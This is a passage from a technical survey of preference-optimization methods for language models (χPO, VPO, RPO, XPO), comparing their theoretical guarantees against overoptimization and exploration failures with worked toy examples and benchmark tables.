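So a given β is a stronger penalty in χPO than in DPO. In the example of the student's two replies, adding the chi-squared term lowers the polite reply's probability from 23% to 15% at β = 1 and from 86% to 33% at β = 0.25. A comparison at equal β therefore favors χPO when overoptimization is the danger, and DPO when the learned reward is right. A fair test would use the best β for each method.

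### The guarantee and its three errors

Let J(π) be a policy's true average reward, n the number of comparisons, |Π| the number of candidate policies and δ the accepted chance of failure. Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy π̂ that χPO learns satisfies the following for every comparison policy π* at once, up to constant factors:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ V e^(2R) √(C(π*) L/n) + β C(π*) + V² e^(4R) L/(βn), where L = log(|Π|/δ).

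The theorem assumes that labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the reference model generated both responses in each pair. It also assumes that the candidate policies include the one that is best for the true reward under the mixed penalty. V must bound the difference in implicit reward, β φ(z), between any two responses under any candidate.

The proof uses the fact that π̂ maximizes its own implicit reward minus both penalties. If π̂ is truly worse than π*, this penalized score must be too low for π* or too high for π̂.

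The penalty and error in the learned reward can both make the score too low for π*. The reward error on π*'s responses is at most √C(π*) × ε, which gives the first term of the bound. The penalty on π* gives the second term, which Huang and colleagues call bias because it remains even when the learned reward is perfect.

Overoptimization means overrating π̂. The reward error on its responses can reach √C(π̂) × ε, but the penalty subtracts about ½β C(π̂). The error minus the penalty is at most ε²/(2β) for any C(π̂), which gives the third term. A KL penalty doesn't cancel the error in this way, because C(π̂) can be enormous while the KL divergence is small.

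Raising β increases the bias and reduces the overoptimization. The best compromise is to set β in proportion to ε/√C(π*), which gives a shortfall of order √(C(π*)/n). Lower confidence bounds gave the same kind of single-policy guarantee for bandits. A developer who doesn't know C(π*) can set β in proportion to 1/√n, which gives a somewhat worse shortfall of order C(π*)/√n. In both cases, β has to shrink as the amount of data grows. If β is fixed, the chi-squared penalty adapts to the amount of data no better than the KL penalty did. Some single β gives the better rate for all comparison policies at once, but Huang and colleagues don't know how to find it from the data.

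The factor e^(4R) is a more serious practical limit. The number of comparisons needed is proportional to this factor, which is about 55 at R = 1 and 485 million at R = 5. When one response is far better than another, it wins nearly every comparison, so the labels give little information about how much better it is. According to Huang and colleagues, the exponential comes from the Bradley-Terry model and appears in all earlier work. χPO removes the exponential in R/β but not e^(4R).

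The assumption about the candidate policies also matters. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that if the policy class is too limited to express the true reward, DPO can reverse preferences and lower the average reward even with perfect coverage. The chi-squared guarantee doesn't cover this case, and pessimism about rare responses isn't an obvious remedy.

Chi-squared has a further theoretical advantage when the goal is to maximize the regularized objective, which is easier than maximizing true reward. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* studies penalties with a strongly convex f, meaning that its curvature never falls below some positive number. Chi-squared meets this condition, but KL doesn't. With a strongly convex penalty, a learner can use its reward estimates as they are, without lower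 confidence bounds, and the amount of data it needs doesn't depend on coverage. Huang and colleagues measure true reward, so their bound still depends on coverage, through the bias from regularization.

There are alternatives to the usual KL penalty besides chi-squared. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* swaps the two arguments of the KL divergence and adds explicit pessimism to obtain a single-policy guarantee, again on the regularized objective. *SquareχPO* (2025) keeps the chi-squared link and extends the method to private and corrupted labels.

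### Four responses and a wrong reward

Huang and colleagues give an example with one prompt and four possible responses, two of which become rarer as the dataset grows. With n = 10 comparisons, the reference model produces a₀ 50% of the time, a₁ and a₂ 5% of the time each, and a₃ 40% of the time. The developer knows that the reward is one of two functions, both of which assign 0.5 to a₀ and 0 to a₃. The true function assigns 1 to a₁ and 0 to a₂, and the other swaps these two values.

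The probability that none of the ten pairs contains a₁ or a₂ is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. In that case, the two reward functions fit the data equally well, and maximum likelihood may return the wrong one. Suppose it does, and take β = 0.1.

DPO multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), using the wrong reward r:

- a₀: 0.5 × e⁵ = 74.2
- a₁: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05
- a₂: 0.05 × e¹⁰ = 1,101.3
- a₃: 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

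The total is 1,176, so a₂ gets 1,101.3/1,176 = 94% of the probability and a₀ gets 6%.

For χPO, the ratios must satisfy z + log z = 10r − c, where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. Trial and error gives c = 3.184. The right side is then 1.816 for a₀, 6.816 for a₂ and −3.184 for the other two. The solutions are z = 1.447, 5.173 and 0.040, respectively. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives the last column of the table.

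| Response | True reward | Wrong reward | Reference model | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.063 | 0.723 |
| a₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| a₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.937 | 0.259 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.016 |

The true value of a policy is half its probability of giving a₀ plus its probability of giving a₁. This is 0.30 for the reference model, 0.03 for DPO and 0.36 for χPO. Both methods used the same wrong reward, but DPO lost most of the reference model's value while χPO improved on it. χPO still falls short of 0.5, the value of always giving a₀, which is the most a learner could safely aim for with these data.

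DPO also made a₀ much less probable, even though a₀ is the better response in every pair the model learned from. Researchers have often seen DPO lower the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses together, and this example shows one way that can happen.

Raising β would largely fix DPO's problem in this example. At a β near 0.6, its policy is worth about 0.34, close to χPO's best of about 0.37, so this version of the example is mainly a warning about small β. To rule out this fix, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt, on which a₀ beats the other responses by only log 2/(2 log n), or 0.15 at n = 10. Any β small enough to exploit that margin also causes overoptimization on the original prompt. With some fixed probability, DPO then has a loss of at least order 1/log n at every β, even with an added supervised fine-tuning term, while χPO's loss is of order 1/√n. Halving 1/√n takes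 four times as many comparisons, but halving 1/log n requires squaring the number of comparisons.

### Tests on summarization and dialogue

Huang and colleagues trained Pythia-1b, an open model with a billion parameters, on about 93,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. For each of 512 posts, GPT-4o judged whether the model's summary was better than the one from the supervised fine-tuning data. The table gives average win rates over three random seeds, with standard errors. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

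| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

DPO and χPO perform about equally after one epoch at β = 0.05, a standard setup for DPO. χPO does better when training goes on too long or β is ten times too small. This is strong evidence that χPO is less sensitive to bad settings, but no evidence that it produces better summaries than tuned DPO. The tests didn't include a β above 0.05, which might have protected DPO during longer training.

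Huang and colleagues also modified the loss in the experiment, because the ratio z made training unstable. They used the link function z^α + γ log z with clipping and searched over α = 1/4 or 1 and γ = 0.1 or 1, two settings that DPO does not have. Judging by the settings they list, only the two-epoch runs at β = 0.05 appear to have used α = 1, the full chi-squared term. If so, the other χPO results came from a penalty between KL and chi-squared in strength. Huang and colleagues expect that penalty to have a similar guarantee with a slower rate, but the experiment is only a partial test of the method in the theorem.

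Two other groups have since tested the chi-squared penalty while proposing rivals to it. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same summarization data at β = 0.01. They updated only a small set of added weights. GPT-4 compared each trained model with the model before training:

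| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO (their method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% ± 1.0 | 51.2% ± 0.8 | 50.8% ± 0.7 |
| 2 | 45.0% ± 1.1 | 48.9% ± 1.1 | 50.6% ± 1.1 |
| 4 | 34.7% ± 1.3 | 48.3% ± 1.1 | 51.0% ± 0.7 |

The pattern from the original test also holds on a model eight times as large. But no method improved much on the starting model, so the comparison mostly shows how well each method avoids making the model worse. After one epoch, DPO and χPO scored almost the same on two general benchmarks.

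Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, compared DPO and its chi-squared version at the same β and learning rate. In dialogue with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, the chi-squared version beat the dataset's preferred responses 53.5% of the time, against 48.5% for DPO. In summarization with another model, it scored 46.0% against DPO's 47.0%. The chi-squared version's dialogue responses were also less varied, with an entropy of 2.37 compared with 2.80 for DPO. This is surprising, because for a given reward and β the chi-squared solution should spread its probability more widely. Training on real data evidently didn't reach the solution the theory describes.

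Small differences like these are weak grounds for ranking methods. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared plain DPO with fifteen variants, which did not include chi-squared, on school mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. None differed significantly from plain DPO over five seeds after correcting for multiple comparisons. The study also found that rankings can reverse as models get larger.

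### What restrains the unseen responses?

Pipano and colleagues raise a deeper objection to both DPO and χPO. Each loss depends only on the ratios between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities for responses in the dataset. Pipano and colleagues prove that the same loss also follows from an objective that penalizes deviation from the reference model only on those responses. Minimizing the loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy stays near the reference model on responses outside the dataset.

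χPO therefore doesn't escape the toy case in which DPO could favor an unseen third response, one that the reference model gives once in a billion times. Its loss reaches its minimum once the implicit rewards of the two recorded responses are far enough apart, and the third can still receive 90% of the probability.

The theorem still holds, because its assumptions exclude such a policy. The policy's ratio on the third response is 900 million, so its implicit reward there would be far larger than any reasonable V. Huang and colleagues argue that this exclusion does no harm in theory, since the policy they want to find never has a ratio above 1 + R/β. The same exclusion wouldn't help DPO, whose target policy may need ratios as large as exp(R/β). But the exclusion has to be enforced, and the clipping in the loss acts only on recorded pairs. Huang and colleagues concede that checking every pair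 of responses for every candidate policy may be impractical.

They also analyze a version that avoids the problem by training a separate reward model and applying the chi-squared penalty to the policy's own responses, as classical RLHF does with KL. The penalty then also applies to responses outside the dataset, and the guarantee no longer depends on V. They didn't test this version on a language model.

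Pipano and colleagues use their result to explain why the probabilities of recorded responses fall. If some unseen response has a reward at least as high as the recorded ones, then under the second objective each recorded response ends up with at most c times its original probability, where c is the ratio at which f is smallest. For DPO, c is 0.37. For χPO, which adds a chi-squared term, c is 0.57, so the term should reduce the fall without preventing it. SquaredPO uses f(z) = ½(log z)², for which c is 1. Even then the probabilities can fall, and preferred responses still lost some probability under SquaredPO, though much less than under DPO.

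A KL penalty also uses the reference model's probabilities as a measure of uncertainty, which is reasonable only if that model generated the data. DPO-style training often uses responses from other models, so the data may contain many examples of a response that the reference model almost never gives. The penalty still counts that response as uncertain. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) tests this in small artificial problems. χPO beat DPO when the reference model gave the best action often enough, but failed when that action was rare under the reference model. PEPO, the paper's ensemble method, worked in both cases.

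### When preferences have no hidden reward

The chi-squared guarantee depends on the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no offline method can have a similar guarantee for general preferences. Without a reward, there may be no best response, so they aim for a minimax winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

Suppose responses A and B each make up half the data, labelers are evenly split between them, and a third response, C, never appears. In one possible world, C always beats B and ties with A, so always giving A is a minimax winner. In another, C always beats A and ties with B, so always giving B is a minimax winner. Both policies have excellent coverage, with a ratio of only 2, but the data look the same in both worlds. If a learner mixes A and B equally, C beats it 75% of the time in either world, and any other mixture of A and B does worse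 in one of them. This couldn't happen under Bradley-Terry, because a tie between A and B would mean they have equal rewards, and C would have to do equally well against both.

Huang and colleagues' theorem also uses two possible worlds and a winner whose ratio is at most 2. For any algorithm and any number of offline comparisons, in one of the worlds some rival beats the learned policy at least 53% of the time on average.

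Huang and colleagues show that a weaker guarantee is still possible. They fit a model of the preferences, then improve the policy over many rounds of self-play, with the mixed chi-squared penalty in each round. The resulting policy is close to a minimax winner if, for every policy, the data cover some strategy that does nearly as well against it as the best response does. In the example, the data would have to include C.

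## How can one loss be made optimistic or pessimistic by changing a sign?

Value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO) adds one term to the loss that fits the reward: the highest KL-regularized score that any policy could reach if the candidate reward were true. Subtracting this term makes the method optimistic by favoring rewards under which the best achievable score is high, while adding it makes the method pessimistic by favoring rewards under which that score is low. Neither version needs a confidence interval, so both are practical for a language model. But the pessimistic version's guarantee depends on a condition that the optimistic version doesn't need and that neural networks generally don't meet.

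### Adding the attainable value

Write ℓ(r) for the usual maximum-likelihood loss, summed over the comparisons. Write J(r, π) for the KL-regularized objective under reward r, and J*(r) for its maximum over all policies, which is the attainable value. As the exact solution showed, J*(r) is the average of β log Z(x) over prompts. VPO chooses the reward that minimizes

- online: ℓ(r) − α J*(r)
- offline: ℓ(r) + α J*(r)

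and then uses the policy π_r that is best for that reward. The constant α > 0 sets the strength of the optimism or pessimism.

Where many comparisons tightly constrain a reward difference, changing it makes the fit much worse, so the extra term has little effect. Where the data don't constrain the difference, the extra term determines it. VPO therefore responds to uncertainty without measuring it. The online form adapts an idea that Kumar and Becker introduced in control theory in 1982 and that later researchers applied to bandits.

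### Why the reward needs a fixed zero

The Bradley-Terry model leaves the reward's additive constant undetermined. VPO fixes this constant by requiring the reward to average zero over responses from a fixed calibration policy, π_cal. Without this requirement, adding ever larger constants to the reward would lower the optimistic loss without limit, and subtracting them would do the same to the pessimistic loss.

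Under this rule, the attainable value measures how much the best policy could gain over the calibration policy π_cal, after subtracting the KL penalty. So π_cal also sets the baseline for judging whether a reward is promising.

### Two replies and no data

Suppose that, for the student's question from earlier, the reference model gives a blunt reply with probability 0.9 and a polite one with probability 0.1. Let β = 1, let the calibration policy be the reference model, and suppose the two replies' rewards differ by at most 2. No labels exist yet, so ℓ(r) is zero for every reward.

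If the polite reply is better by 2, the rewards must be 1.8 for the polite reply and −0.2 for the blunt one to average zero. Then Z = 0.9e^(−0.2) + 0.1e^(1.8) = 1.34, and the attainable value is log 1.34 = 0.29. If the blunt reply is better by 2, the rewards are −1.8 for the polite reply and 0.2 for the blunt one, Z is 1.12, and the attainable value is 0.11.

| Assumed reward | Attainable value | Polite reply's probability under the best policy |
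|---|---|---|
| Blunt better by 2 | 0.11 | 1.5% |
| Both equal | 0 | 10% |
| Polite better by 2 | 0.29 | 45% |

The optimistic loss favors the policy in the last row. The reference model gives the blunt reply most of the time, so there is more to gain if the polite reply is better. This policy gives the polite reply 45% of the time, and a labeler will soon compare the two replies.

The pessimist picks the middle row and returns the reference model. This holds for any number of responses. When π_cal is the reference model, that model scores zero under every permitted reward, so the attainable value can't be negative. It equals zero only if all responses have the same reward, in which case the reference model is already optimal.

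A few labels change both answers. Suppose the blunt reply wins the optimist's first comparison. The reward that favors the polite reply by 2 then has a loss 2 higher than the reward that favors the blunt reply by 2, but its attainable value is only 0.18 higher. The optimist therefore switches to the blunt reply unless α is above about 11.

Suppose the polite reply wins the only comparison. Without a bound, maximum likelihood would push the reward gap toward infinity. Pessimistic VPO with α = 1 stops at a gap of about 1.4, and the resulting policy gives the polite reply 30% of the time. If the polite reply wins 73 of 100 comparisons and α = 10, the policy gives it 22% of the time, compared with 23% under maximum likelihood. Both values of α are the square root of the number of comparisons, the rule in the offline theorem below. This pessimism is statistical because it fades as labels accumulate,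 which a KL penalty of fixed strength does not do.

The choice of calibration policy can reverse these preferences. If π_cal always gave the polite reply, the attainable value would be 1.91 if the blunt reply were better by 2, and −1.51 if the polite reply were better by 2. The optimist would then favor the blunt reply, as the reference model already does.

### From a reward to a loss on the policy

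J*(r) contains the intractable sum Z(x), but the identity behind DPO again removes it. For every response y,

r(x, y) − β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = β log Z(x).

The right side doesn't depend on y, so the left side has the same average over any distribution of responses. Average it over π_cal, where the reward averages zero, and only the second term remains:

J*(r) = −β E_cal[log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

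In the table's last row, this gives −(0.9 log(0.55/0.9) + 0.1 log(0.45/0.1)) = 0.29, as before. Every policy that gives some probability to each of the reference model's responses is the best policy for some calibrated reward. One can therefore drop the reward and minimize over policies directly. Leaving out a constant, the loss is

DPO loss + s × αβ × E_cal[log π(y|x)], with s = +1 online and s = −1 offline.

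Here the DPO loss is a sum over pairs. The new term lowers the probability of responses from the calibration policy when training is online, which leaves more probability for other responses, and raises it when training is offline, as supervised fine-tuning on those responses does. Mei and colleagues show that treating each token as a separate decision gives the same loss.

The offline term also equals αβ KL(π_cal ‖ π), up to a constant. If π_cal is the reference model, this is the usual KL penalty with its arguments reversed. Unlike the usual penalty, it loses weight relative to the data as the dataset grows, when α grows as the square root of the number of comparisons.

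This translation removes the online loss's bound on the reward gap. The example limited the gap to 2, but a policy's probabilities can go to zero, where their logarithm is minus infinity. With two replies, the loss has a minimum only if the polite reply has lost more than 0.9α comparisons and won more than 0.1α. If either count is too low, longer training keeps pushing one reply's probability toward zero. A small α and a limited number of training steps have to replace the bound.

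### What the online theorem promises

In online VPO, the current policy writes two responses to a new prompt, a labeler compares them, and the learner refits the policy to all comparisons so far. The theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response. The feature vector has length at most 1 and the weight vector has length at most C. With high probability, the total shortfall over T rounds satisfies, up to logarithmic factors,

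Σ [J*(r*) − J(r*, π_t)] ≲ exp(2C + C/β) √(κdT),

where r* is the true reward, π_t is the policy in round t, and κ is the largest ratio of π_cal's probability for a response to the reference model's. The average shortfall per round falls like 1/√T, as it does for optimistic bandit methods.

The proof splits each round's shortfall in two:

J*(r*) − J(r*, π_t) = [J*(r*) − J*(r_t)] + [J(r_t, π_t) − J(r*, π_t)].

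The first bracket is positive only if the best value achievable under the chosen reward r_t is lower than under the true reward r*. In that case, VPO can have selected r_t over r* only if r_t fits the data better, and the bracket is at most (ℓ(r*) − ℓ(r_t))/α. The second bracket is the amount by which r_t overestimates the policy's value. Labels on the policy's own responses reveal such errors, and with d features, r_t can be badly wrong in only about d independent ways.

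The exponential factor is a serious weakness. The exp(2C) part comes from the Bradley-Terry model, as does the exponential in R in χPO's bound. The exp(C/β) part arises because the proof must compare the policy's responses with those of π_cal, while both responses in every labeled pair come from the current policy. The calibration responses may be up to exp(2C/β) times rarer under that policy than under the reference model. For C = 1, the whole factor is about 20 at β = 1, 163,000 at β = 0.1 and 3.6 billion at β = 0.05.

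The theorem's recommended α is also divided by this factor, so it gives almost no optimism when β is small. The theorem therefore does little to explain results at β = 0.1, the value used in the summarization experiment below. In the offline setting, explicit pessimism removed the exponential dependence on 1/β, but this proof doesn't remove it for optimism.

### Why the offline form is pessimism

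A standard pessimist picks the policy first, judging each candidate by its worst plausible reward. Offline VPO works in the opposite order. It picks a reward first, knowing that the policy will then be the best one for that reward:

minimize over r: ℓ(r) + α × (maximum over π of J(r, π)).

Mei and colleagues show that the order makes no difference when the reward is linear in its features. For a fixed reward, J is concave in the policy, because the average reward is linear in the probabilities and the KL penalty is convex. For a fixed policy, ℓ(r) + αJ(r, π) is convex in the reward. The chosen reward and policy then form a saddle point. No other reward lowers the objective against that policy, and no other policy raises it against that reward. It follows that the VPO policy also solves

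maximize over π: minimum over r of { J(r, π) + ℓ(r)/α }.

This is the pessimistic problem with a penalty in place of a hard limit on the loss. The adversary may choose any reward but is penalized for fitting the data poorly. For each policy, this is equivalent to choosing the worst reward whose loss is within some margin of the best fit. The margin depends on α and the policy, whereas standard pessimism uses the same margin for all policies.

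The accompanying theorem sets α to √N for N comparisons and bounds the shortfall by a quantity of order 1/√N, times coverage factors. The bound contains exp(C) but not exp(C/β). One coverage factor depends on how well the data cover the features of the optimal policy, much as in single-policy concentrability. Another depends on how well they cover the difference between the *learned* policy and π_cal. If the learned policy moves in a direction that the data do not cover at all, the square of this second factor can grow in proportion to N, which makes the bound useless. The theorem is therefore weaker than the single-policy guarantee for lower confidence bounds.

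### How VPO performed

Mei and colleagues first tested both signs on two small artificial problems, a bandit with ten arms and a problem with 50 possible responses and linear rewards, averaging over 50 runs. Online, with a well-chosen α, VPO had less total regret after 1,000 rounds than a learner using maximum likelihood alone, although it had slightly more during the first 100. Offline, VPO's policy was closer to optimal at every dataset size they tried.

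The offline test on language models used ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Mei and colleagues paired the correct answer to each of 1,119 training questions with each of three wrong answers, which gave 3,357 comparisons. They trained Flan-T5-XL and two Llama 2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, for 3,000 steps and tested them on 1,172 other questions. DPO's accuracy declined as training went on, but VPO's did not.

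However, π_cal in this test was the distribution of correct answers, so the pessimistic term was ordinary supervised training on those answers. The experiment is good evidence that such training prevents the decline. But we can't conclude from it that reasoning about the worst case helped, since we would expect extra training on correct answers to raise accuracy anyway.

For the online test, a small PaLM 2 model wrote summaries of Reddit posts and a larger one labeled them. The loss lowered the probability of rejected summaries from earlier rounds, and α shrank as training went on. (Whether lowering these probabilities makes a model explore at all is a separate objection, which a later section takes up.) After 5,000 steps, Mei and colleagues compared VPO's summaries directly with those of online DPO:

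| Initial α | VPO wins | Ties | VPO loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 44.7% | 14.3% | 41.0% |
| 0.1 | 45.0% | 14.3% | 40.7% |

Changing the bonus coefficient α tenfold changed the win rate by only 0.3 points, which would be surprising if the bonus caused the lead. The larger α also made the win rate against the starting model fluctuate more during training.

A further test trained Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, for three rounds, each with new prompts, using labels from a small ranking model. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to GPT-4's own, here with a correction for length. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades conversations from 1 to 10.

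| Round | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, VPO | MT-Bench, DPO | MT-Bench, VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 22.5% | 7.53 | 7.50 |
| 2 | 22.1% | 21.8% | 7.55 | 7.62 |
| 3 | 22.2% | 22.2% | 7.46 | 7.61 |

VPO led DPO on AlpacaEval after one round but not after three, though it kept a small lead on MT-Bench. The comparison also favored VPO, because Mei and colleagues tried two ways of collecting labels and reported the better checkpoint, whereas the DPO scores came from another group's paper. At most, the results suggest that VPO learns somewhat faster on one benchmark.

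### DPO plus a supervised term

Developers had added a supervised term to DPO before anyone had a theory for it, mainly because DPO tends to lower the probability of preferred responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, supplied a theory at about the same time as VPO, and arrived at the same offline loss from the other direction. They start with the pessimist's problem:

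maximize over π: minimum over r of { η (E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)) + average fitting loss }.

The policy π_base is a fixed baseline and plays the part of π_cal. Subtracting its average reward removes the constant that Bradley-Terry leaves undetermined. Swapping the maximum and the minimum lets them solve for the policy exactly, and the DPO identity then turns the reward into a policy. The result, regularized preference optimization (RPO), minimizes

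average DPO loss + ηβ × E_base[−log π(y|x)].

This fitting loss is an average and VPO's is a sum, so η corresponds to α/N. In practice, Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline, so the new term trains the model to imitate those responses.

They illustrate the effect with a version of the toy case in which DPO can favor a response that no labeler saw. RPO selects the winning response because the supervised term is smallest when that response has probability 1.

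The supervised term addresses a gap that Pipano and colleagues found in both DPO and χPO, whose losses don't constrain the probabilities of responses outside the dataset. Because probabilities add up to one, a term that keeps the probability of recorded responses high also keeps the probability of unrecorded ones low. According to Liu and colleagues, changing β in the DPO loss can't do this, because β only changes how strongly each pair affects the policy update, while the supervised term changes the update's direction.

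Their main theorem concerns the original problem, in which the policy is chosen first. With η and β both proportional to 1/√N, the shortfall in true reward against any comparison policy π is at most of order

[(1 + e^R)² (C² + 1) + KL(π ‖ π_ref)]/√N,

where rewards lie between 0 and R, and logarithmic factors are left out. Here C measures how well the data cover π and the baseline, relative to the reward class. It doesn't involve the learned policy, so this is a proper single-policy guarantee, unlike VPO's offline bound. But the number of comparisons needed still grows like e^(4R), as it did for χPO.

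Liu and colleagues retrained two chat models of about 7 billion parameters, changing only the supervised term. GPT-4 compared the answers on 150 prompts held out from the preference data:

| Starting model | RPO preferred to DPO | MT-Bench, RPO and DPO | AlpacaEval 2.0, RPO and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on Mistral | 56.0% | 7.38 and 7.28 | 23.3% and 21.2% |
| Based on Gemma | 54.0% | 7.92 and 7.69 | 15.5% and 15.4% |

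RPO did better in every comparison, but the margins are small. With 150 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 4 points, so neither head-to-head result is convincing by itself. Preferred responses kept a notably higher probability during RPO training than during DPO training, which is a clearer result. But the supervised term directly optimizes that probability, so this doesn't by itself show that the answers were better.

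### When the order of choosing matters

Both derivations of the offline loss swap the order of a maximum over policies and a minimum over rewards. The swap is valid if the reward class is convex, meaning that the average of any two rewards in the class is also in the class. Liu and colleagues assume something slightly weaker. Linear rewards form a convex class, but the functions that a neural network of fixed size can represent generally don't.

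In the two-reply example, the practical loss can produce a "pessimistic" policy that does worse than the reference model. Suppose there are still no data, and the reward model can represent only the two extremes, where either the blunt reply or the polite reply is better by 2. The loss selects the reward first, and the one with the lower attainable value, 0.11, favors the blunt reply. The polite reply's probability then drops from 10% to 1.5%. If the polite reply is in fact better by 2, the policy's expected reward is 0.17 lower than the reference model's.

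A pessimist who picks the policy first would keep the reference model, because any move away from it does worse under one of the two rewards. The practical loss would also lead to the reference model if the reward class contained the average of the two rewards, which gives both replies equal rewards, but the class doesn't contain that average.

Huang and colleagues use their four-response example to prove that the supervised term can fail in this way even with plenty of data. For any sample size n, there is at least a 6% chance that neither rare response appears in the data and the two candidate rewards fit equally well. The reference model gives the rare responses equal probabilities, so swapping their rewards doesn't change the attainable value either. The extra term is therefore the same for both candidate rewards, whatever its strength, and the method may return the policy for the wrong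 reward.

At n = 10 and β = 0.1, that policy has a true value of 0.03 on the prompt where the rewards differ, the same as plain DPO's. Picking the policy first would produce one that gives the safe response 83% of the time and each rare response 8% of the time, for a value of 0.50 whichever reward is true.

The two-prompt version of the example therefore also rules out a single-policy guarantee for the supervised term, because the loss there shrinks no faster than 1/log n at any β. If β is at most 1/(2 log n), the shortfall against always giving the safe response can stay at 1/16 or more, however large n is.

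The failure depends on a reward class with only two members and a tie between them that breaks the wrong way. A large network may come close to representing the average of two rewards, so the harm in practice could be small. But the proof that the swap is safe doesn't cover reward classes that are only approximately convex.

Liu and colleagues' main theorem still holds without convexity, since it covers general reward classes as long as the learner picks the policy first. However, its extension to DPO plus a supervised term, the loss that developers use in practice, fails without convexity. VPO's offline theorem also holds, but only for the linear rewards it assumes.

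Optimism avoids the problem because the online loss subtracts the attainable value. Minimizing this loss means choosing the reward and the policy together to make ℓ(r) − αJ(r, π) as small as possible. Both choices are minimizations, so their order doesn't matter for any reward class. Huang and colleagues call the contrast with pessimism surprising, since an optimistic version of the loss has guarantees for general policy classes without any convexity condition.

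## Why might online training need deliberate exploration?

Online training may need deliberate exploration because a model gets labels only on the responses it generates. If the best response is rare under the reference model, online DPO may go a very long time without producing it, and labels on other responses won't show that a better one exists. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this delay can grow exponentially as β shrinks. Their method, exploratory preference optimization (XPO), adds an exploration bonus to DPO and has a theoretical guarantee that avoids this exponential growth. The experimental evidence for the bonus is much weaker than the theory.

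### A rare response that online DPO misses

Each round of online DPO samples two responses from the current policy, adds the labeled pair to the data, and refits the policy. Exploration is passive because new responses come only from this random sampling.

In Xie and colleagues' example, a single prompt has two possible responses, a common one with a reward of 1/2 and a rare one with a reward of 1. The reference model gives the rare response with probability exp(−1/(8β)), which is one in 518 at β = 0.02. The learner chooses between the reference model and the best policy under the KL-regularized objective. That best policy almost always gives the rare response.

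The first pair will probably contain the common response twice. Every policy predicts a 50% chance for a response against itself, so the DPO loss is the same for both candidates. The proof breaks this tie in favor of the reference model, and the next round starts exactly as the first one did. With a fixed positive probability, every policy scores at least 1/8 below the optimum for up to ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds:

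| β | Rounds |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.05 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 259 |
| 0.01 | 134,000 |

At β = 0.02, the chance of missing the rare response in all 259 rounds is about 37%. If that happens, the shortfall is closer to 3/8 than to 1/8. The reference model scores 0.5, while the best policy scores about 7/8, which is a reward of 1 minus a KL penalty of β log 518, or about 1/8.

The tie-breaking rule is plausible because a pair of identical responses gives the DPO loss a gradient of zero, so training that starts at the reference model stays there. Xie and colleagues also prove a version of the result for any reference model and K possible responses, with K between 4 and exp(1/(8β)). They assign a reward of 1 to the response that the reference model produces least often and 0 to the rest, and online DPO can then miss the good response for K/2 rounds. They add that offline DPO and iterative DPO,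 which collects a large batch of pairs between updates, fail in the same way.

At β = 0.1, a common choice for DPO, the guaranteed delay is less than two rounds. But rewards and β affect the delay only through their ratio, so a reward gap of 5 at β = 0.1 causes the same delay as a gap of 1/2 at β = 0.01. Smaller values of β are also used in practice. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) reports that the best setting for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, was about 0.01 to 0.02.

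A bigger difference between the example and practice is that real training uses thousands of prompts, and what a model learns on one prompt changes its responses to others. This effect could make the rare response easier or harder to find, and the proof doesn't cover it. A later section discusses results in which passive sampling is enough.

### What XPO changes

XPO repeats three steps:

1. For a new prompt, draw one response from the current policy and one from the reference model.
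2. Have the labeler compare them, and add the pair to the data.
3. Choose the policy that minimizes

DPO loss + α × (sum of log π(y|x) over all responses drawn from the reference model so far).

At the end, the developer keeps the best policy, which they can identify using validation data. The loss is the online loss of value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO) with the reference model as the calibration policy, except that the labeled pairs come from a different source. As before, α sets how strong the optimism is.

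In the two-response example at β = 0.02, the first pair again contains the common response twice, so the reference model and the other policy have the same DPO loss. The log-probability of the common response is about 0 under the reference model and −18.75 under the other policy. Any positive α therefore breaks the tie in favor of the other policy, and the labeler compares the rare response with the common one in the second round. Online DPO would take about 259 rounds on average to produce that comparison.

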